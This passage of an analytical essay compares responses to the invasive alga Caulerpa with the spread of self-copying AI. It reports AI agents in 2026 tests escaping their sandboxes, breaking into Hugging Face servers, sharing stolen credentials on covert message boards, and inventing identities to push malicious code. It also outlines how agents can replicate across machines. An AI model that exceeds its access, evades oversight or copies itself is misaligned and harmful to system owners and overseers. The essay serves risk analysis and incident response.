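Neighbouring infestations also determine how long the work must last. Carlsbad needed only one campaign because the only other known infestation in California was being treated at the same time. Port-Cros and Le Pradet could not remove the alga from neighbouring areas, so their work amounts to containment, repeated every year. This has worked for a surprisingly long time, but it might fail after a few years without money or volunteers, and both were already getting scarcer along that coast in 2015.

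Speed is less closely tied to success than the contrast between Monaco and Carlsbad suggests. At Barbat a response within five weeks did not keep the alga away, and Majorca's fairly prompt response failed outright. West Lakes waited about a year and Le Pradet three, and both achieved most of their aims. Delay does harm by giving the alga time to grow, and growth rates vary widely. According to GIS Posidonie, a new colony grows two- to tenfold a year, so one square metre becomes between eight and a thousand square metres in three years. After the same delay, one diver can still clear the colony in one bay, while removal is hopeless in another.

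Returning to check mattered at least as much. The divers at Port-Cros returned twice a year and expected to find the alga. At Chiavari they returned once in the first eight months, and at Barbat the last reported check came little more than a year after the removal. Some of the apparent successes in the table may be there only because people stopped looking before the alga came back. For example, a table drawn up in 1999 would have listed Barbat as an eradication.

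## How much of the difference was due to speed?

To judge what California gained by starting within 17 days, we need to know how much alga a delay adds. The simplest model assumes that the area doubles at regular intervals. If a colony starts with area *A*₀ and doubles in time *T*, its area after a delay *D* is:

*A* = *A*₀ × 2^(*D*/*T*)

At Monaco the alga grew 10,000-fold, from one square metre in 1984 to one hectare in 1989. Its area increased by a factor of about 6.3 a year, doubling about every 4.5 months. Later growth was much slower. De Vaugelas, Meinesz and colleagues, in *Standardization proposal for the mapping of Caulerpa taxifolia expansion*, put the affected area at about 4,600 hectares at the end of 1997. In the proceedings edited by Williams and Grosholz, Meinesz gives 13,100 hectares for the end of 2000. These figures imply that the area grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year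 and took two years to double. GIS Posidonie's lower total for 2000 would put the annual factor between 1.2 and 1.3.

The table shows how many times larger the area becomes after various delays. The middle rate is only illustrative. Montefalcone and colleagues calculated an average rate of 1.63 a year for the expansion in Liguria, which is closer to the slow rate.

| Delay | At 6.3 a year | At 2.8 a year | At 1.4 a year |
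|---|---|---|---|
| 17 days | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| 74 days | 1.45 | 1.23 | 1.07 |
| 1 year | 6.3 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 28 months | 74 | 11 | 2.2 |
| 5 years | 10,000 | 172 | 5.4 |

If the alga at Carlsbad grew at the early Monaco rate, its area increased by about 9%, or just under 100 square metres, in the 17 days between discovery and treatment. At Monaco, its area grew 10,000-fold in the five years between the first sighting and the day a biologist recognised the problem. The model doesn't independently predict that increase, because the growth rate was calculated from it. The comparison is also unfair, because the two periods cover different stages of the response.

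The alga's estimated growth in 17 days stays small under other assumptions. De Vaugelas and colleagues date Monaco's first hectare to 1990, not 1989, which lowers the estimate to 7%. Tenfold growth a year, the fastest rate GIS Posidonie reports for new colonies, raises it to 11%. The season matters more. Woodfield and Merkel cite studies in which the alga stopped growing below 15 °C and started again at 17 to 18 °C. If all of Monaco's growth took place in six warm months, the area doubled about every ten weeks in those months, and 17 days in June would add 19%. Even that would have added little to the work at Carlsbad.

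### Where the model breaks down

The model needs a consistent measure of area, which the Mediterranean records don't provide. The alga covered most of the hectare recorded at Monaco in 1989, but the 4,600 hectares recorded in 1997 included bare seabed between colonies. Treating the two figures as equivalent gives an annual growth factor of 2.9. If the alga covered only a tenth of the affected area in 1997, as the aerial survey of the French coast suggested, the factor was about 2.2. More people were also looking for the alga by 1997, so some of the apparent growth came from better searching.

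Growth also slows as a colony ages, as the failed forecast of sixfold growth showed. De Vaugelas and colleagues give a rougher guide based on divers' observations. A newly colonised site usually had less than 1,000 square metres of alga for the first three or four years. The alga passed that size in the fourth or fifth year, and within a few more years its colonies were scattered over more than ten hectares. On this timetable, people have about three years to find and remove a new colony while it is small.

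By the same scheme, however, Carlsbad was already in the most advanced class when divers found the alga there. Just over 1,000 square metres of it were scattered over 42 hectares. The French mappers thought an infestation that widespread was too large to map precisely, but the Californians mapped theirs patch by patch because they could pay divers to search the whole lagoon. Whether a response comes too late therefore depends partly on its budget.

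The model's most important omission is that boats and fishing gear carry fragments of the alga to new places. If each square metre of alga founds new colonies this way at a constant rate, the number founded each month grows in proportion to the area, and half of all the colonies founded so far will date from the last doubling time, which is 4.5 months at Monaco's early rate. A single new colony can matter more than a doubling of the original patch, because it starts in a place where nobody is looking.

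The number of jumps per square metre depends on boats and currents, which differ greatly between sites. The alga had reached Cap Martin by 1987, when the Monaco colony was probably a quarter of the size of the one later found at Carlsbad. Yet searches along the Californian coast found no sign that the alga had left the lagoon. Faster action cannot explain why the alga seems to have escaped from the smaller colony but not the larger one.

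### Shelter, money and warning

The sheltered lagoon is the most serious alternative explanation to speed, because it would have helped a slow response too. Huntington Harbour provides a partial test, because the alga, contractor and method were the same as at Carlsbad and the site was even more enclosed. Anderson describes two small basins surrounded by houses and joined to the outer harbour by large pipes. The Los Angeles Times reported the first treatment dive there on 9 October 2000, 74 days after the find on 27 July. (The California Coastal Commission dates the find to August, which would shorten the delay somewhat.) The crew took about four times as long to start as at Carlsbad, but the eradication still succeeded.

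But the delay made the alga harder to find. According to the Commission, treatment ran through the winter, when the alga had died back and lay dormant in the sediment. Surveys the following summer found that nearly all the treated patches were dead, but they also found alga in untreated parts of the ponds. The crew probably missed some of it because so little was visible in winter.

It is also uncertain how far the alga would have spread in California if nobody had acted. According to NEMESIS, extensive spread along the open coast was unlikely. The Commission's staff were more cautious in 2001, writing that the whole Californian coast had to be treated as at risk until better information was available. If NEMESIS is right, the eradication saved some lagoons and harbours, but an invasion on the Mediterranean scale was unlikely even without it.

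California never showed that its method would work in a place like Monaco. California Water Boards lists about $600,000 in programme expenses for developing treatments suited to open coasts with strong waves. That work was still under way after the agencies had announced the eradication.

Money may explain as much of the difference as speed does. The Croatian team at Malinska started about two years late and still cleared the harbour, where the alga was scattered over 1.6 hectares. But it grew back in neighbouring colonies, which had covered another 1,900 square metres. The team stopped work in 1997 because of financial problems, according to its report in the proceedings edited by Williams and Grosholz. The contractor at Carlsbad had the money to keep searching for three years after the last find. The Croatians might have succeeded if they had been able to pay for a second and third round.

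National borders were less of an obstacle at first than they became later. In 1989 and 1990 the alga was known in only two countries, whose governments could have agreed on a plan. In California, SCCAT had to coordinate more bodies than that and had no legal authority over any of them. By the end of 1992 the alga was also in Italy and Spain, and each country could reinfest its neighbours. More countries were therefore involved partly because the response was slow.

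California was fast partly because it had forewarning, emergency money and divers already on site, so it makes little sense to weigh these against speed as separate causes. Anderson thinks forewarning saved weeks or months. Three more months of growth at the early Monaco rate would have added 58% to the alga at Carlsbad, making the work more expensive but probably not hopeless. The warning may have affected what people decided more than when they started. A team that had never heard of the alga could easily have spent the first year studying it.

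The people who ran the programme seem to have taken a similar view. A Society for Ecological Restoration page, which gives staff of the San Diego water board as contacts, lists eight critical elements of a successful eradication. Rapid response comes first, and the belief that eradication is possible comes second. Most of the others concern persistence and learning, such as steady funding, repeated surveys long after the last find, and measuring how well the surveys and treatments work. The list is drawn from one success, so we cannot tell from it which elements were necessary. But the failures elsewhere give some support to the emphasis on persistence, since several began with a patch that divers cleared and then stopped checking.

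### Removal at Monaco in 1989 or 1990

In August 1989 the alga covered about a hectare at Monaco, close to the 1.2 hectares affected at Huntington Harbour eleven years later. The harbour total is the sum of the Commission's figures of 0.37 acres for the western pond, 1.9 for the eastern pond and 0.74 for the adjoining channel.

The resemblance is misleading because Huntington Harbour had hundreds of small, scattered plants in shallow ponds, while Monaco had an unbroken carpet down to 35 metres. *Introduction of the tropical alga Caulerpa taxifolia* (Meinesz and Hesse, 1991) describes the Monaco site as relatively exposed. Carlsbad is a better comparison for the amount of living alga, but Monaco had about ten times as much.

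Even so, divers could plausibly have cleared the Monaco colony. The Californian crews eventually covered about 1.8 hectares of seabed with sheets, an area larger than the whole colony. In Croatia, thin black plastic killed the alga within three months without chlorine. The alga left no seeds or fertilised eggs, and the biologists knew of no other colony. The museum's divers also knew the site well.

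Partial removal could also have helped. At the early growth rate, a colony that lost 90% of its area would have needed 15 months to grow back. Divers could have kept it from getting bigger by removing 84% of it every year, and a smaller colony would have sent out fewer fragments. This would have been hard work, but it would have become easier as growth slowed. At the growth rate of the late 1990s, removing 29% a year would have been enough.

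Clearing Monaco early might not have stopped the alga, mainly because nobody was looking for the colonies elsewhere. The alga had been growing at Cap Martin since at least 1987, but the biologists in Nice did not know this. The colony near Toulon covered ten square metres in September 1990. If it had grown as fast as the one at Monaco, it would have reached one square metre around June 1989, two months before Meinesz's first dive below the museum. A team that cleared Monaco in autumn 1989 would probably have left at least two other colonies growing.

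Each extra site makes complete success less likely. If a team has an 80% chance of clearing any one site, its chance of clearing all three is about 51%. Meinesz, de Vaugelas and Hesse (1993), in *Spread of the introduced tropical green alga Caulerpa taxifolia*, name seven further colonies between Saint-Cyprien, near the Spanish border, and Livorno, 240 kilometres east of Monaco. With Monaco and Cap Martin, that makes nine sites, and the chance of clearing them all falls to 13%. One of the seven, Les Lecques, probably began with an emptied aquarium, so no amount of work at Monaco would have prevented it.

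An 80% chance is also generous for Monaco itself. At Chiavari, 2.2 square metres of alga on rough rock grew back after divers first cleared it, although Montefalcone and colleagues report that people eventually eradicated it. Much of the Monaco colony was too deep for long dives. Storms could have torn sheets off an exposed seabed, and the museum was probably still releasing fragments. Nobody had yet shown that any method could eradicate an infestation of this size. Even in 2000, according to the Society for Ecological Restoration, there was no proven method for one as large as those in California.

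An attempt in 1989 or 1990 would probably not have eradicated the alga from the Mediterranean. It would have had a better chance of confining the alga to a short stretch of coast for some years, provided that France and Monaco both kept paying for the work and divers removed new colonies as they appeared. Later work at Port-Cros showed that this could succeed around one island. Doing the same along the whole coast from Toulon to Italy would have been much harder, but there were far fewer sources of new fragments in 1990 than when the Port-Cros work began.

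### Late recognition and late action

During the detection lag at Monaco, the alga grew from one square metre to one hectare, about 13 doublings. Over the next 28 months, from Meinesz's first dive to the scientists' call for eradication in December 1991, the known area grew from one hectare to 30, about five more doublings. Measured in hectares, the response delay did far more damage, especially as the alga kept spreading for years after 1991. But the detection lag probably did more to rule out eradication, because it turned an hour's work for one diver into thousands of hours and let the alga establish itself in at least two other places. The authorities then lost their chance of containment because of the response delay.

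California did not detect the alga much faster. Woodfield and Merkel think it had probably been in the lagoon for at least four years before anyone found it. They do not explain the estimate, but it fits Monaco's early growth rate, at which a one-square-metre patch would have taken almost four years to reach the size found in the lagoon. If they are right, the 17 days from discovery to first treatment were only about 1% of the time the alga had been there.

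Carlsbad's advantage at discovery was therefore perhaps a year's less growth and no known colonies elsewhere. At sixfold growth a year, the alga would have covered less than 30 square metres in 1998, so inspecting the lagoon that year might have saved more work than any improvement in the response.

If the Californians had recognised the alga in June 2000 but waited 28 months to act, its 1,047 square metres would have grown to nearly eight hectares at the early Monaco rate, almost a fifth of the area over which the colonies were scattered. Eradication would then have meant covering much of the lagoon's eelgrass with plastic, and SCCAT might well have given up. At the slower rate of 2.8-fold a year, the alga would have covered a little over one hectare, about as much as in Monaco in 1989 but in calm, shallow water. Eradication might still have been possible, at several times the cost.

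Waiting years would have put the Californian success at serious risk, but judging by Huntington Harbour, waiting two or three months probably would not have. The agencies needed to start within the next growing season or two, and they started much sooner.

### California had the Mediterranean to learn from

The Californians acted quickly largely because the Mediterranean response had failed, so Monaco and Carlsbad are not separate tests of slow and fast action. The spread in Europe led scientists to petition for the federal ban, gave Woodfield a reason to suspect *Caulerpa*, and convinced officials that waiting was dangerous. Woodfield writes that press coverage of Carlsbad led to the discovery at Huntington Harbour, so the two Californian finds were not independent either.

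Monaco was the first place this strain invaded, and every place that later tried to remove it could learn from what happened there. Carlsbad is therefore better compared with other places that had been warned. The authorities in Majorca and Croatia knew about Monaco when they found the alga on their coasts, but most of their attempts to remove it failed or only partly succeeded. A warning evidently wasn't enough without a suitable site and the money to keep returning to it.

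This dependence also makes it hard to say what California would have done if it had been invaded first. If someone had pulled up the patch below the museum in the spring of 1985, there would have been no *Killer Algae* and probably no federal listing in 1999. Aquarium owners would still have kept the same hardy strain, and one could still have emptied a tank into the lagoon. The divers surveying eelgrass in June 2000 would have brought up an unfamiliar green seaweed that was not known to have invaded anywhere. They might still have reported it, because it had killed a patch of protected eelgrass, but it is hard to believe that treatment would have started 17 days later.

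## Which AI harms can spread by copying themselves, and how fast?

The aquarium strain spread because a broken piece could grow into a new colony. Self-copying AI harm spreads in a similar way, when an AI system, or software or instructions driven by one, makes working copies of itself on other machines. People often treat four different things as one. An AI agent might copy itself to other computers. Malicious software might use an AI model to find its next target. Harmful instructions might pass from one agent to another in messages or documents. And people copy downloadable models, which nobody can then recall.

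A language model consists mainly of its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers set during training and stored in ordinary files. An agent is a model connected to a harness, software that lets the model run commands and receive the results. Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which most computers on the internet lack.

### How fast an ordinary worm can double

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. Slammer, the best-known fast worm, began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. The alga at Monaco took about 1.4 million times as long to double. Within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90% of the machines it could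 infect, at least 75,000 in all.

Slammer was fast because it was tiny. The whole program was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet of data, so a copy could send itself to random addresses without waiting for replies. Early on, each copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second. With 75,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion possible addresses, it would have hit one about every 14 seconds. The measured rate was higher, about seven new infections a minute, which suggests that there were more vulnerable machines than the researchers could count. (A population growing continuously at that rate would double in about six seconds, so 8.5 may be slightly too slow.)

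An earlier worm, Code Red, had to wait for each machine to answer, and in July 2001 its infections doubled about every 37 minutes. But it infected more than 359,000 machines, several times Slammer's known total. The number of machines a worm can infect depends on how many share the weakness it uses, and its speed mostly determines how soon it infects them. Slammer's growth slowed after about three minutes because its copies were competing for network capacity and hitting machines that were already infected.

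Slammer carried no destructive code, but its traffic alone led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) reports that the worm also disrupted data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre near Seattle. Many sites blocked the worm's traffic within an hour, which relieved the networks but did nothing to limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. Microsoft had released a fix before the weakness became public, and Slammer infected only machines whose owners had not installed it.

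### Agents that install copies of themselves

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts an agent as self-replicating only if it deploys a complete, working replica on other machines without human supervision. The replica must include the weights, the application code and the software they need to run. According to *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), a model cannot normally read its own weights, but an agent with access to the files that hold them can copy those files. The copy is exact, so the resulting population would be clones, like the colonies descended from the Monaco patch. The same paper explores a different route, in which a model writes the code and training material for its own offspring. Its starting models have at most about 1.2 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), roughly a hundred-thousandth as many as the largest model in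 the copying tests described below.

Studies from 2024 found that some models copied their weights when researchers gave them access to the destination, or tried to when told that they would be replaced. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, a set of tests of the separate skills involved in self-copying. These include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

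AISI still thought models were unlikely to manage the whole process in real conditions. The models did best on simplified versions of the early steps, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on a new machine and stay there. Success rates on separate steps also overstate the chance of completing all of them. An agent with a 60% chance at each of four independent steps would complete all four only 13% of the time.

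In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the steps together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They placed an agent on one machine and a deliberately vulnerable web application on another, then told the agent to break in, copy a model and its harness to the second machine, and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

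Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, succeeded in 9 of the 47 runs in which it did not refuse the task, or 19%. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B reached 33% on a single GPU. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81%, compared with 6% for Opus 4, released nine months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 33%, while GPT-5 never succeeded. But the Claude and GPT models were copying Qwen's weights, because they could not access their own weights on their companies' servers. Their results therefore show how well a stronger model can do the work, but they don't show that Claude or GPT can escape by copying itself.

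The team also tested whether a copy could make further copies. It set up four machines with different cloud providers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first. The model broke into the second machine and started a copy there, which did the same to the third, and so on to the fourth. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, with no human help. The researchers then stopped the chain while the last copy was still working.

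These tests were much easier than a real attack. Each target had one simple weakness, no defences, suitable GPUs and a login stored where the agent could find it. The prompt also gave the target's address. But nobody had trained the models for the task, and the newest ones tested date from spring 2026. AISI reports that the length of cyber tasks models can complete alone has been doubling every few months, so these success rates are probably already out of date.

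The tests also don't show that a model would copy itself without being told to. Air and colleagues cite an AISI finding of no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations up to 2025, and a study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when their service was under pressure and they had access to a cluster of machines. Whether a model tries therefore seems to depend heavily on the situation. But a criminal who wants a worm can tell a model to copy itself, and the smaller Qwen models need only one GPU, which rents for one or two dollars an hour. Despite the rising success rates, Anthropic and OpenAI have both stopped using autonomous replication as a threshold in their rules for when a model needs stronger safeguards or can be released.

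### How fast could copies of an agent grow?

Suppose each copy makes one attempt an hour, succeeds with probability *p* and keeps running. The number of copies is then multiplied by 1 + *p* every hour and doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *p*) hours. The table applies this formula to the larger Qwen model, whose success rate, again excluding refusals, was 19% against the first target but only 6% at the third step of a chain.

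| What makes the copies | Size of one copy | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer, 2003 | 376 bytes | 8.5 seconds |
| Code Red, 2001 | About 4 kilobytes | 37 minutes |
| Qwen agent, if every attempt worked | About 119 gigabytes | 1 hour (calculated) |
| Qwen agent at 19% | About 119 gigabytes | 4 hours (calculated) |
| Qwen agent at 6% | About 119 gigabytes | 12 hours (calculated) |
| Aquarium strain at Monaco, 1984 to 1989 | About 1 centimetre | 4.5 months |

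Counting refusals as failures lowers the 6% to about 1.4% and lengthens the doubling time to two days. But AISI notes that people can cheaply stop a downloadable model from refusing, so the 6% rate better indicates what a determined attacker could achieve.

An agent cannot spread as fast as Slammer, partly because its files are about 300 million times as large. Sending its 119 gigabytes over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, typical of a good server in 2003, would take more than two and a half hours. Faster connections and smaller models reduce this delay. An agent also has to study each machine before breaking in, whereas Slammer sent the same packet every time.

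Even so, the supply of targets would probably limit such a worm more than its speed would. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. At the slowest rate in the table, ten days allow about 20 doublings, enough in theory for a million copies, but the agent would run out of machines long before that. It needs vulnerable, internet-accessible servers with powerful GPUs, and the researchers think finding them is probably the main obstacle. Owners may also notice the intrusion sooner than usual if it uses their expensive GPUs or moves more than 100 gigabytes onto their disks, although heavy GPU use and large file transfers are routine at companies that work with AI.

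### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI agents had attacked real computer systems during tests. The incidents involved unauthorised access, deception and some spread of malicious code, but none of the detailed accounts describes a model copying itself to another machine.

The largest case was the intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that it was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses, in an environment meant to have no open internet access. On 8 July, agents got out of that environment and looked for the answers to their test. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and took passwords, private code and data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI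 began investigating after an alert on 19 July and connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July.

On the Hugging Face servers, the agents installed a small control program that fetched new orders every five seconds. This resembles self-copying only in that the agents' control extended to more and more machines. The program contained no model, and the agents sent its orders from elsewhere. OpenAI's account of the intrusion mentions no copying of model weights. Agents of this kind are easier to stop than a worm because whoever runs the model can turn it off.

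OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained access to three organisations' systems. The prompts had told the models they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. Anthropic states that Claude did not exfiltrate itself in any of these cases. The earliest incident was in April, and the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

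In one of the runs, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour, before the library's security system removed it. The package did not copy itself. A worm would have used each of those systems to publish or send more copies.

AISI had a similar experience in late July. Its *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public project, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this was not an escape, although *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) groups it with escapes from test environments. The same article reports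 that OpenAI disclosed two more escapes on the same day.

### Malware that uses a model to find its next target

A worm could use a model running on another computer instead of carrying one with it. A small program would infect an ordinary computer, send the model a description of what it finds there, and receive instructions for reaching the next machine. The victim's computer would not need a GPU, so far more machines could be targets. The attacker would need either a stolen account or access to a model and money to pay for its use. Every copy would depend on the model, which is a weakness because a company that sells access can close the account. An attacker who runs a downloaded model on a private server would avoid that risk.

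A model would most help a worm spread where machines have different weaknesses. Slammer used a single weakness and entered through a channel that few other programs needed, so network staff could block almost all its traffic with one rule. In Palisade's chain, the agent found and used a different weakness on each machine, so one rule or one software fix would not have stopped it.

The evidence that such malware already spreads by itself is indirect. Palisade gave its agents the address of each target and did not test whether they could find one on the open internet. One of Anthropic's incidents partly fills that gap. A research model that could not reach its intended target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application using well-known techniques. It stopped once it concluded that the company was real. This was slow compared with Slammer, which tried nearly half that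 many addresses a second, but the model did not need tens of thousands of machines to share the same weakness.

Criminals already use agents to attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining hacking software originally made for testing defences with cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. So the model access a worm would need is now easy to get. But the NCSC was describing people who use AI to attack more often and more quickly, not software that spreads without them. It added that none of the weaknesses involved was new.

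Three weeks earlier, the NCSC's annual report had seemed less alarming on this point. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, wrote that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found software flaws. Both statements can be true if attackers were mostly using AI against old flaws that owners had never fixed. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the same annual review, forecasts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

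### Instructions that pass from agent to agent

Instructions need even less to spread. The receiving agent already has a model and the computing power to run it, and its owner pays for both. The instructions need only reach an agent that acts on text from strangers and can write text that other agents will read. In 2024 Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated a "prompt worm", a piece of text that made AI applications repeat it in their output, where other applications picked it up.

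The closest real case developed inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face intrusion. On 12 May 2026 an agent in training could not get a file it needed, so it left a note in a shared software store asking for the file. The next day other agents began finding notes like this, and some wrote their own. Agents gradually came to use the store as a message board, where they exchanged requests, commands and stolen credentials.

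On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the store. OpenAI took it offline the next day, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. On 8 July agents began building another message board in a different part of the same service. The research model behind most of the intrusion had trained while the earlier board was in use, and OpenAI thinks training had rewarded improvising such channels. Deleting the old messages therefore could not remove the behaviour. On 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

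On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. Divers at Port-Cros had a similar problem when shoots grew back from rhizoids buried in a patch that looked clear.

The agents passed on useful information and a way of working, and each decided what to write. This was not quite a prompt worm, since OpenAI does not describe a fixed text that made each reader reproduce it. But OpenAI does list, as one cause of the incident, messages that drew other models away from their goal. The agents also had a strong reason to look for help, since 93% of the tasks they discussed on the board came from the 198 that no model had ever solved, which made up only 22% of the test.

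In a similar case on the public internet, one of AISI's agents left messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, inviting other agents on the same challenge to cooperate. It explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. The agent also tried to plant instructions where strangers' AI tools might follow them. Those instructions would have spread beyond the test if the tools had passed them on.

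Nobody has measured a doubling time for instructions. A message is small enough to travel as fast as the Slammer worm did, so the pace would depend on how often agents read new text and how many others see what they write. Instructions would spread slowly among agents that check a shared page once a day, but if a company's agents answer one another's messages within seconds, the instructions could spread widely before any employee had read one of the messages.

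### Models that people download

Downloadable weights are the most widespread of the four, and the only one that does not copy itself. People download them, usually legally, because the models are useful, much as aquarium owners pass on cuttings of a pretty, hardy plant. Running a large model takes GPUs, but copying its weights takes only disk space and an internet connection. The rate of copying therefore depends on demand, and the number of copies can grow very quickly after a popular release.

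The developer cannot recall copies of a downloadable model that other people hold. AISI points out that the developer cannot fix those copies either when someone finds a way around the safeguards. Users can also switch off any separate monitoring. A safer version may become popular, but the old one will keep working for anyone who has saved it.

Downloads also make it easier for agents to copy themselves. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the same model from Hugging Face instead of transferring the weights from its own machine. It had worked out on its own that the model was available there. Air and colleagues saw this behavior most often with Claude Opus 4.6. An agent that can do this needs to transfer only its harness and instructions, so defenders who watch for large transfers between infected machines would miss it.

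Developers have much more control over weights they have never released, but they can still overlook a copy. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI shut down the family of research models involved and locked away their weights. By 23 July, staff had reported that all of this work was shut down. Six days later, OpenAI found another version from the same family still running and shut it down too.

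## Which lessons carry over to self-copying AI, and which do not?

Several writers have compared AI with invasive species, but they mean different kinds of spread. In the law journal article *Python Hunting*, Stone and Stone discuss the Burmese pythons of the Florida Everglades, which probably descend from abandoned pets. They think Florida's python laws and eradication programmes can help lawmakers regulate abandoned objects that AI controls, such as driverless taxis and delivery robots. Abandonment is also probably how the hardy aquarium strain reached Carlsbad, where someone seems to have dumped it and left other people to deal with it, but an abandoned taxi does not make copies of itself as the alga does.

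TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* describes a study of AI systems that can evolve. According to the study, an efficient self-replicating system would eventually divert energy and computing power from people. TechRadar adds that if one AI learned to escape human control, every other AI could immediately learn how to do it, which would be impossible in nature. Both parts of that claim are overstated, because bacteria pass useful genes to one another, and a model learns from another only if it reads what the other wrote or somebody retrains it. OpenAI's agents did teach one another through their message board, but over days and weeks.

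The forum post *The Next Ecology* predicts self-replicating programs that modify themselves faster than a lone programmer can respond. It warns most about small software projects, which much other software depends on and which, unlike large companies, may not be able to pay for strong models and security teams. Money also mattered in the fight against *Caulerpa* at Malinska, where the Croatian team's funding ran out.

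### Acting before the facts are settled

At Monaco, waiting a year to learn where the alga came from would have saved money only if the chance of an escape was below 1/*g*, where *g* was the factor by which the alga grew that year. The same rule applies to software, but *g* can become large within days. Hugging Face announced its intrusion on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later. If the intruder had been a program whose copies doubled daily, there would have been 16 times as many copies by then. Waiting for the explanation would have saved money only if the chance of real spread was below one in 16.

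The rule falls short because it counts only the cost of clearing. Pulling up a square metre of seaweed by mistake costs almost nothing, but shutting down a model that thousands of businesses use is expensive from the first hour, whether or not it has copied itself. If a step costs *F* and would prevent a loss *L* from a real threat, it is worth taking when the probability that the threat is real exceeds *F*/*L*. That threshold is 5% when the loss is 20 times the cost, and 50% when the loss is only twice the cost.

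The lesson about acting before there is proof carries over well to steps that take little effort and are easy to reverse, such as disconnecting a machine, cancelling a stolen password or suspending one account. These resemble filtering the museum's outflow, which made sense before anyone had proved a leak. It applies much less to withdrawing a whole product.

Knowing the origin also matters more for some software than it did for the alga. A diver can remove seaweed without knowing which tank it came from. But the agents that entered Hugging Face's servers were working from elsewhere, so cleaning those servers would not have stopped them from trying again. OpenAI could switch them off once it knew they were its own. Responders therefore need to look for the source while they contain the damage. Finding the source helps less if each copy carries its own model, because the copies can keep running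 without the source.

Blame can get in the way of both tasks. The museum at Monaco had reason to resist any precaution that looked like an admission of fault. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm doubts that this will hold in practice. A company's lawyers may doubt it too, since the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over break-ins that the two companies themselves disclosed.

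### Deciding who may act

Those investigations also show how long a regulator can take. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October, about three months after OpenAI's disclosure. In early December it was still assessing the replies, and formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. The EU's AI Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether the Commission has jurisdiction over incidents that happened during tests. Similarly, in 1989, officials in France and Monaco each told Meinesz that the alga was outside their jurisdiction.

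The comparison is a little unfair to the Commission. An investigation establishes fault, and none was needed to stop the agents because the companies had already stopped them. The Commission's AI Office also had no enforcement powers until 2 August, after the incidents.

The 1999 federal listing of the aquarium strain is the best support for settling responsibility in advance, because it had already determined who would lead the first response at Carlsbad. American lawmakers have considered something similar for AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A single federal authority would make it clearer who decides. But if the override covered state reporting rules, it would also remove most of the incident reporting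 that American law now requires.

SCCAT is a counterexample, since it succeeded without legal authority over anyone. Formal responsibility can even slow a response if everyone else waits for the responsible body to act.

The people who control the machines and accounts can usually act fastest against self-copying software. An owner can unplug a server, a cloud company can suspend a customer, and a developer can turn off a model that it hosts. European guidance partly reflects this. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), developers of general-purpose AI who sign must make particular senior managers responsible for handling serious incidents and ensure they have enough staff, money and computing power. The code is voluntary, but the European Commission released it to help companies comply with the AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

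This settles who is responsible inside a company, but not between companies. When Anthropic published its account of its models entering three organisations' systems, it had managed to reach only two of the organisations. If a model had left a copy running on the third organisation's server, the copy would have kept running while Anthropic tried to reach someone there. Somebody needs the authority to disconnect a machine in that situation, and it would be much easier to decide who before the first case than during it.

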